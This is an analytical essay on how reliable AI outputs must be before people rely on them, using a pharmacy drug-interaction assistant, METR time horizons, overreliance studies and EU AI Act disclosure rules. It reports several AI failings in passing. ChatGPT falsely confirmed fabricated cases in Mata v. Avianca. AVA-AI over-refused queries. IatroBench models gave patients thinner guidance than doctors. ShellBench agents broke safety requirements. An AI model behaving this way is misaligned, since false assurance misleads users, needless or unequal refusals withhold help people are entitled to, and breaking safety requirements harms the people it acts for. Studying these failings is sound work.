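The threshold can also differ between approvals and warnings. Among the 2,000 routine queries, the assistant's approvals and warnings are both right about 95% of the time. If a wrong approval costs 100 and a wrong warning costs only 10, because the customer goes without a harmless combination, the thresholds are 98% for approvals and 80% for warnings. The pharmacist should therefore check the approvals but can act on the warnings without checking them.

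Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only a share *k* of errors, the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*kL*). For *k* = 0.8 it is 97.5%, lower than before, because the pharmacist catches fewer errors for the same effort. Checking every answer at the pharmacy would then cost 24,800, including the losses from 48 missed errors, which is slightly more than relying on every answer would cost.

An answer can meet a low threshold of this kind and still not be good enough to use. An answer to a garbled query still has a 12% chance of being wrong after such a check, so the expected cost of using it is 14, including the check. If asking the customer to come back tomorrow costs 10, the pharmacist should do that instead. If she can't check the answer, she has to choose between relying on it and going without, so 10 replaces *c* in the original formula and the threshold is 90%.

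### Do stakes change belief or only action?

Choosing a value for *L* means judging how bad an error would be, and philosophers disagree about whether such judgements belong in science. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. He thought that accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should require more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

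Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people act on them. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and a mistake would be more serious in some than in others, so a scientist couldn't choose one threshold that suits every decision. The developer of a drug assistant is in a similar position, since it doesn't know which customers have weak kidneys.

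Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 by showing that value judgements can enter before anyone calculates a probability. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the pollutant dioxin, disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Whichever way they classified the borderline slides, they made one kind of mistake more likely. People who grade an AI model's answers face the same problem. If 60 of the pharmacy assistant's 240 errors are borderline and the graders count them as correct, its measured accuracy rises from 97.6% to 98.2%, which takes it past the 98% threshold. Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good one, but users need to know how the graders treated doubtful answers.

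Some philosophers go further and hold that stakes affect whether a person *knows* something, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Jeremy Fantl, Matthew McGrath and Jason Stanley are among its best-known defenders. Suppose the pharmacist sees a "yes" of a kind that is right 99% of the time. One customer would suffer mild discomfort if the two drugs interacted, and another would probably die. A typical argument for pragmatic encroachment would run:

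1. If the pharmacist knows that the drugs don't interact, she may act on that without checking.
2. When the second customer asks, she may not act on it without checking.
3. So when the second customer asks, she doesn't know that the drugs don't interact.
4. When the first customer asks, she does know, on exactly the same evidence.

Jessica Brown argues against the first premise with the case of a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove but should still check the patient's notes before operating. A defender can reply that the surgeon doesn't know either, or that hospital rules require the check whatever she knows. Brian Weatherson offers an alternative in which stakes affect whether a given degree of confidence amounts to belief, but not whether that confidence is justified. Survey evidence also counts against the intuition behind pragmatic encroachment. In "Nothing at Stake in Knowledge"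 (2019), David Rose and many colleagues found that raising the stakes made little difference to whether people in a range of countries said that someone knew something.

Both sides would tell the pharmacist to check before she answers the second customer. They differ more over what she can go on believing after she answers the first. If she remembers "these drugs don't interact" as a settled fact, she may repeat it next week to a colleague whose patient has much more to lose. It is safer to remember that the assistant said so and is usually right, because that stays true whatever the stakes.

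### Better than the alternative

A comparative bar requires only that the model do better than whoever would otherwise decide. Suppose the clinic's night nurse judges 85% of drug combinations correctly from memory. The assistant is right 89.1% of the time, so it passes a comparative bar and fails the 98% one. If she can't reach anyone and has to decide, she does better by following the comparative bar, since ignoring the assistant would raise her error rate from 10.9% to 15%. If she could phone a pharmacist at a cost of 2, she should compare the assistant with that call rather than with her own memory.

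The relevant alternative may be a person and a model working together. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) discuss complementarity, a standard that a team meets if it makes smaller errors than either the person or the model would alone. They point out that an unskilled person and an inaccurate model can meet this standard and still do badly. Complementarity is also a fact about past cases, so a user can't use it to decide whom to believe about a new one.

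They would treat a history of complementarity as one indicator of a team's reliability, and they want researchers to report its costs. If working with the assistant reduces the pharmacy's errors from 240 to 200, it saves 4,000 units a month, but extra deliberation at half a unit per query would cost 5,000.

Complementarity, where a person and an AI together outperform either alone, has also been hard to achieve. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that human–AI teams did better on average than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments predate current models, but as models improve, they will outperform more of their users.

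This seems to support AI Preemptionism, the view that the output replaces the user's own reasons. Lange rejects that view and thinks the usual objections to it apply more strongly to AI than to human experts. An AI system's success may lead users to assume that it has already taken into account whatever they know. Its outputs also show no hesitation on questions it can't answer reliably. And professionals who always defer to it may lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes.

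The cost threshold suggests a role for the weaker partner's opinion. Take the 2,000 routine queries, on which the assistant is right 95.5% of the time, and a pharmacist who is right 85% of the time and makes her mistakes independently. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the assistant is right about 79% of the time, so she shouldn't substitute her own answer. When they agree, the answer is right about 99.2% of the time:

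0.955 × 0.85 / (0.955 × 0.85 + 0.045 × 0.15) = 0.992

That is above 98%, so she can rely on the answers she agrees with and check the other 363 or so. If her checks are perfect, the total loss from checking and remaining errors is about 2,100 units, compared with 4,000 for checking all 2,000 answers and 9,000 for checking none. The policy is worthwhile if the effort of forming her own opinion first amounts to less than about one unit per query. It depends on her keeping her skills and on her mistakes being independent of the assistant's, which they won't be if both learned from the same outdated textbook. If her judgement became no better than a coin toss, her agreement would leave an answer's reliability at 95.5%.

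### Tasks with many steps

If a user relies on twenty separate answers and each wrong answer does its own harm, the harms add up and the threshold for each answer stays the same. But each step in a twenty-step task must be much more reliable if one wrong step ruins the whole task. If errors are independent and uncorrected, a twenty-step task with 99% reliability per step succeeds with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. A 95% chance of success requires 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.74% per step, and meeting the 98% threshold for the whole task requires about 99.9% per step.

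Assumptions about errors greatly affect the success rate. If the model corrects half its mistakes before they do damage, a twenty-step task with 99% reliability per step succeeds about 90% of the time. If all its errors fall on the same 1% of tasks, the success rate is 99%.

There is evidence that agents struggle with long sequences of actions and that correcting mistakes helps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the peer-reviewed version, attributes much of the later progress to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes. But METR acknowledges that very few of its tasks punish errors, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*. An agent can correct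 some mistakes by trying again, as when a program fails, but it can't recall a payment sent to the wrong person.

People who delegate the same task every week need it to succeed each time. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports results from ShellBench, a 2026 benchmark of personal tasks involving email, calendars and bills. The best performer, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half the tasks. Across all models, about 10% of attempts with a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement.

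### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements show how much the required success rate affects what one can delegate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times human experts on software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. When an agent can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

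Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives a 50% horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. The gap was proportionally wider for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, on METR's older set of tasks.

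Marcus objects that people can learn nothing about reliable performance from a graph of 50% success. On the cost formula, a 50% bar is right only if a check costs half as much as an uncaught error, and an 80% bar only if it costs a fifth as much. Such ratios may hold for some programming, where a failed attempt wastes an hour and a test reveals the failure, but they don't hold for the pharmacy.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. An estimate made by extending the usual kind of curve would be fragile. With horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1/(1 + *t*/16). The horizon is then about 20 minutes at 98% and 10 minutes at 99%. If the 80% horizon were 3 hours instead of 4, the 99% horizon would be under 4 minutes. The shape of the curve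 is also doubtful in this range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes.

Even the 50% figures are uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human timings as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the rate at which horizons double was much more robust.

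An agent can also succeed consistently on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern is partly the consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measure, and it lets people learn which tasks to give the agent.

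METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, because they are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. Naam compares the horizons with success rates inside AI companies, and estimates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. These minutes aren't equivalent to METR's, because people who already know a project finish its tasks faster than METR's contractors would.

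OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can need substantial correction, so checking it may take a lot of effort.

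METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A week-long horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence about work that requires judgement, which is often the hardest to check.

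### Errors that many users share

The cost threshold reflects only the harm an error does to one user. If a thousand pharmacies ask the same assistant about the same drug combination, they may all get the same wrong answer.

Suppose a thousand pharmacies each get an answer from a model, and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about ten pharmacies will get a wrong answer. If all the pharmacies get the same answer, there is a 99% chance that none gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all do. The expected number of errors is ten in both cases, so if each error causes a loss of 100, the expected loss is also the same, at 1,000.

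But total harm isn't always proportional to the number of errors. If local hospitals can treat only 50 poisoned patients at once, and each further case does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the expected harm from the shared error is 1% × (50 × 100 + 950 × 1,000) = 9,550, an average of 955 per error. The threshold therefore rises from 98% to about 99.8%. An individual pharmacist has no reason to use the higher figure, because her own answer is just as likely to be right whether or not errors are shared.

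Asking someone else is also less likely to catch a shared error. A second pharmacist who consults the same assistant provides no independent check, and a different model trained on much the same data may provide little. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that this loss of independent judgement can outweigh a gain in accuracy. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Even when an algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own assessment, the hires can be worse overall if both firms use it than if each judges for itself.

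Sharing a model also has an advantage, because one correction can protect everyone who uses it. If a pharmacist's check leads the developer to fix an answer before nine other pharmacies act on it, the check prevents ten errors instead of one. With *L* = 100, a check that costs 2 would then be worthwhile if the answer was less than 99.8% reliable. The pharmacist bears the whole cost but receives a tenth of the benefit, so she will check less often than would be best for all ten. A developer or professional body can make up the shortfall by paying for random checks on everyone's behalf.

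## What users must know about reliability

A model can be reliable without its users having any reason to think so. Suppose two pharmacists use programs that look identical, and neither knows how accurate her program is. One program is right 99% of the time and the other 60%. According to process reliabilism, the pharmacist with the more accurate program has justified beliefs and the other does not, even though neither could defend her beliefs better than the other. Internalists object that a person needs reasons she can grasp herself, so on their view neither pharmacist is justified.

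### Entitlement without reasons

Some philosophers hold that people can be entitled to a belief even if they can't cite anything in its favour. *Epistemic Entitlement*, an encyclopedia article, illustrates Fred Dretske's version with the right to vote, which citizens have whether or not they know it. Dretske held that people have a right to beliefs they can't reject, unless a responsible person with the same evidence would have avoided them. For example, someone who looks at a bright screen can't help believing that a bright screen is there.

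On this account, the pharmacist is entitled to believe that the screen shows "yes", but not that the drugs are safe together. She doesn't have to draw that further conclusion, since she can look the combination up or suspend judgement.

Tyler Burge's version of entitlement gives the pharmacist more support because it extends to the word of other people. If the output of a reliable program she uses is enough like another person's word, she might be entitled to believe it, as long as she has no reason for doubt.

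The philosopher Michael Williams objects that if evidence can defeat an entitlement, the believer has a duty to be able to answer appropriate challenges. This seems too demanding for young children, who know many things they couldn't defend, but it is reasonable to expect it of a pharmacist whose customer asks, "Are you sure?"

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, defends a stricter internalism. Language models can transmit information reliably, Hila argues, but people have knowledge only if they understand why a claim is true or, failing that, consistently evaluate the reliability of its source. Hila worries that dependence on models will erode understanding. But a pharmacist who can't explain a drug interaction can still meet the second requirement if she has good evidence about the assistant's reliability. This internalism therefore allows users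 to rely on a model with a known track record, though not on one they know nothing about.

### Reasons that institutions supply

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept that a process's reliability can justify a belief. They argue that a theory meant to guide action must also require users to have reasons for thinking a system is reliable, because a person deciding whether to rely on it can judge its reliability only from her own perspective. The original version of computational reliabilism already required such reasons, and Schmidt and Blatt add an account of where ordinary users can get them.

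They also argue that reliability belongs to the user and the system together. Their main example is KIARA, a project developing a robot to help emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. If the robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%", a novice may take this as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more cautious. The robot also produces a map designed to detect radiation from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this could misread the map in a contaminated laboratory, even though the map works as intended.

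The officer can't examine the robot's software, which hundreds of developers may have worked on. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most users need certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards. Developers would give certifiers a "construction model" that lists the main components, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Certifiers would also check whether training prepares users to interpret the outputs. The officer would then rely on the map because the certifier had vouched for the system.

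This is a sensible division of labour, but certifiers make mistakes too. Suppose a certifier passes 95% of the systems that meet its standard and 10% of those that don't. If half of all applicants meet the standard, about 90% of certified systems do. If only one applicant in ten meets it, the figure falls to 51%. A hospital therefore needs to know something about the certifier's record and the systems developers submit. Schmidt and Blatt expect public scrutiny to expose bad certifiers, but this can happen only if someone discovers the errors. A certificate also covers only the version the certifier examined, so frequent updates can make it out of date.

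### Reading an instrument or accepting testimony

What the pharmacist needs to know depends partly on whether she treats the output like a thermometer reading or like a colleague's statement. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) compares the two. For instruments, it uses Ernest Sosa's account, which requires that the instrument be reliable in the situation and that the user have a basis for assuming so, such as repeated good results or advice from other people.

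Theories of testimony often place stricter requirements on the speaker than on the listener. In Burge's account, the listener needs no evidence that the speaker is reliable. But many philosophers require the speaker to have beliefs, intentions or responsibility for what she says, and they usually conclude that machines can't testify. Jennifer Lackey's account is more permissive because the statement must be reliable, but the speaker need not know that it is true.

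Iizuka proposes to look at how the user treats a machine's output rather than at what the machine is. A person who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 normally interprets the reading and concludes that it is about 1:55, not exactly 1:55:06. People can interpret a chatbot's sentences in the same way, or they can take them at face value, as they would a friend's answer.

A pharmacist who takes "yes" at face value believes the drugs are safe together. If she treats it as an instrument reading, she concludes the drugs are probably safe, because answers of this kind are right 95.5% of the time. The instrument model is better for deciding whether to rely on an output, because the threshold for relying on it applies to a probability. But she needs to know the error rate to use this model, and an answer in fluent English doesn't look like something that needs interpreting.

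Iizuka also considers whether users could manage without a reliable source by filtering what it tells them. Suppose a source is right 60% of the time, and a user accepts 90% of its true statements and rejects 90% of its false ones. The share of her resulting beliefs that are true is:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.931

If people could filter this well, they would need to know much less about a model's accuracy. Iizuka leaves open whether they can.

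### Judging a chatbot like other sources

Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots defeat the methods people normally use to judge unfamiliar sources. He discusses five:

| Method | Why Magnus thinks it fails for chatbots |
|---|---|
| Consider the source's authority | A chatbot models text, has no separate model of the world and has no concern for truth |
| Consider the style | It can write like an expert whether or not the content is correct |
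| Consider whether the claim is plausible | This can expose absurd claims, but it can't support plausible ones, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish guesses from assertions |
| Test the source on what one already knows | Being right about one topic says little about the next |
| Compare several sources | Asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, adds little |

Magnus calls the fourth method "calibration", by which he means testing a source on some questions before trusting it on others, not agreement between confidence and accuracy. In 2023, ChatGPT could describe inductive risk quite well but made serious mistakes about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a closely related idea. One of its answers named the philosopher Karl Popper as a source of the thesis, which the name alone rules out. Someone who had tested ChatGPT on inductive risk would have wrongly trusted what it said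 about the thesis.

Many systems now cite sources, which partly restores the first and last methods. If the assistant links to a regulator's warning, the pharmacist can judge the regulator's authority and compare the warning with the answer, but only if she opens the link. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* discusses Magesh and colleagues' test of three legal research tools that cite sources: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The versions they tested hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, and some of these hallucinated answers cited a real source for something it did not support.

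A lawyer can discover that a case is invented by searching for it, but she has to read a real case and understand its legal force to discover that it doesn't support a claim. If she does that, she has checked the answer and is no longer relying on the model. If the citation alone reassures her, Magnus's worry about style applies to citations too.

Citations can still be useful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an earlier finding that sources helped users reject incorrect answers, while explanations increased reliance. Sources and explanations both made users less willing to ask follow-up questions.

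Magnus also rejects summing up chatbots' reliability in one percentage, because accuracy depends on the chatbot, its version, the topic and the prompt. That is a good reason not to publish a single figure for everything, but it doesn't count against measuring one version's accuracy on a specified population of queries. Such a measurement would give the pharmacist evidence that none of Magnus's five methods provides.

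### Humility, access and epistemic injustice

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* asks what a system must offer a user beyond accurate outputs, and proposes three conditions:

- **Epistemic humility:** the system shows where its reliability is limited and what to do about it, and it keeps doing so when the user asks for confirmation.
- **Epistemic access:** the user can see what evidence supports a claim and why the system selected it, and she can challenge the output.
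- **Resistance to epistemic injustice:** the system doesn't give people's knowledge or needs less weight because of who they are.

The framework treats all three as necessary, so a system that does very well on one can't make up for failing another.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT answered that they were. A humbler answer, admitting that the cases might not be real, could have helped the lawyers catch the error. A test that scored only ChatGPT's first answers would have missed the false assurance.

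Users must also be able to interpret a model's warnings. AVA-AI, an assistant for policy research, declined 40–70% of queries when its library held about 50 reports, and users took its refusals as a sign that the tool was weak. After the library grew to more than 4,000 reports, AVA-AI declined fewer than 10% of queries, and users began to read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

For the third condition, the paper discusses IatroBench, a set of medical scenarios. Researchers wrote 22 of them in two versions, with the same clinical facts presented as a patient's question and as a doctor's. Across five models, the doctors' versions received more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on reducing a dose safely, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral. A referral contains no false statement, so counting errors wouldn't reveal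 the difference. A hospital that tested a model only on doctors' questions would overestimate the help its patients would get.

Humility and access therefore help a user decide which outputs to accept, and the third condition can expose failures that an average conceals. But warranted reliance may not always require all three. Suppose an assistant displays only "yes" or "no", and an independent laboratory has shown that it is right 99.99% of the time on queries like the pharmacist's. She can't inspect or challenge its reasoning, but she seems to have excellent reason to rely on it.

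The framework could cover this case, because it allows other forms of audit when a company can't disclose how its system works. On that reading, a certificate could provide much of the access the user lacks. But the framework sets no numerical thresholds for its conditions, so it can't be used to decide whether a particular assistant passes.

### Do people rely more on accurate models?

Iizuka's filter works only if people accept correct outputs much more often than incorrect ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used four experiments to test how reliance responds to accuracy. The first three involved 123, 128 and 420 psychology students, who each answered 30 reasoning questions and then received advice on five of them. Most groups received the advice in a conversation with a language model that the researchers had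 instructed to argue for a particular answer.

On the first four questions, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether she adopted its answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adopted the answer after an accurate record | After a mixed record | After an inaccurate record |
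|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversations | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

When students received feedback, they followed a model with an accurate record more than one with an inaccurate record. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference, although the instructions in the first two experiments warned students that the model might be wrong. Those students rated the consistently wrong model as wrong more often, but they still followed it.

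With feedback, students relied on the model according to its record, but that record could mislead them. In the third experiment, the model always argued for the wrong answer to the last question, and students started out about 95% confident in the right one. After four accurate answers with feedback, 67% of them gave up the right answer. Four successes in a row show only that reliability is at least about 47%, at 95% confidence, so they were a weak basis for deferring to the model. When the model stated its answer without a conversation, only 25% switched, which suggests that its arguments accounted for much of the switching.

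These experiments also give a rough idea of how well people filter. On the first question, before the model had any track record, students in the first two experiments who disagreed with it switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, if a source were right 60% of the time, the beliefs people adopted from it would be right 69% of the time, far below Iizuka's 93%. On the last question in those experiments, which covered something the students were unsure about, they followed correct and incorrect advice at similar rates, so filtering would add nothing.

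An ordinary assistant doesn't set out to defend wrong answers, so these results may exaggerate how often one would mislead people. But studies with different designs point in the same direction. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants faced six hard questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their model almost always got wrong.

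In the second study, with 812 participants, access to the model cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 17% to 1%. Correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those with access asked the model slightly less often and got 17% right, compared with 33% for those without access.

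Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants presumably didn't know that the researchers had picked questions on which the model fails. If they had found such models accurate on other topics, following the advice may have been reasonable given what they knew, even though the process was unreliable. The experiments show how much harm this can do when users don't know where a model stops being accurate. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin found a related problem in 2021. People in their study relied more on an older kind of model when the data was unlike its training data.

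*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which researchers planted plausible errors in a model's answers. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 77 people used the model for a quiz, a summary and a trip plan. Those who let more errors into their work tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start without reading the task carefully. The study doesn't establish that these habits caused the overreliance, since less engaged participants might be more prone to both.

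Pharmacists need feedback to learn the assistant's weaknesses, but random checks give each of them too little. A pharmacist who sends twenty queries a day at an error rate of 2.4% gets a wrong answer about every two working days. If the pharmacy checks 3% of answers at random, she will hear about one of those wrong answers roughly once in 70 working days. The pharmacy therefore has to pool the results from all its staff and tell them which kinds of answer have been going wrong.

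### What a provider would have to disclose

Until she has experience of her own, the pharmacist depends on what the provider discloses. Under a conditional guarantee, the provider must state the conditions and explain how to recognise them. For copied answers, the provider could display a "matched record" label with the record's date and the two matched drug names, which she can compare with the prescription. The provider should also say how often the label is wrong and who checks the records, because she can't see either from the screen.

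Under statistical reliability, the pharmacist or her employer needs the error rate, the number of test cases behind it and a description of the uses they were drawn from. The clinic also needs error rates for each kind of query, to reweight them for its own mix of queries, and the pharmacist must be able to tell the kinds apart. Separate figures for approvals and warnings would help too, since a wrong approval and a wrong warning have different consequences. The provider must also give the date of the test, the version it tested and the rule graders used for doubtful answers.

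Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act will require some of this information for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. Article 13 sets out what else those instructions must contain.

| Information | Standard that needs it | What Articles 13 and 15 require |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions under which an answer can't be wrong | Conditional guarantee | Only the intended purpose and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy |
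| How to recognise those conditions | Conditional guarantee | Information that helps to interpret outputs, where applicable |
| Error rate | Statistical reliability | Accuracy levels and metrics |
| Population of uses tested | Statistical reliability | Relevant information about the test data, where appropriate |
| Error rates for subgroups | Statistical reliability | Performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate; nothing explicit about kinds of query |
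| Date and version of the test | Statistical reliability | Nothing explicit about the test date |

An intended purpose is much less restrictive than a guarantee's conditions. The purpose "checking whether two medicines are safe together" covers all 240 of the pharmacy's wrong answers, except perhaps those to garbled queries. A declared accuracy of 97.6% could also be true and still mislead the clinic, unless the instructions described the test population or warned that unusual combinations lower accuracy. The Act's requirement to mention foreseeable circumstances could produce such a warning, but the Act doesn't specify how precise the warning must be.

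These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to a pharmacy assistant that needed independent assessment as a medical device. A general chatbot that a pharmacist consulted on her own initiative would usually fall outside both articles.

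The Act addresses the instructions to the "deployer", here the pharmacy. That suits Schmidt and Blatt's division of labour, because a manager has time to compare error rates and a pharmacist with a customer waiting does not. The manager would still have to turn the figures into a rule the pharmacist can apply at the counter, such as relying on labelled answers and looking up the rest.
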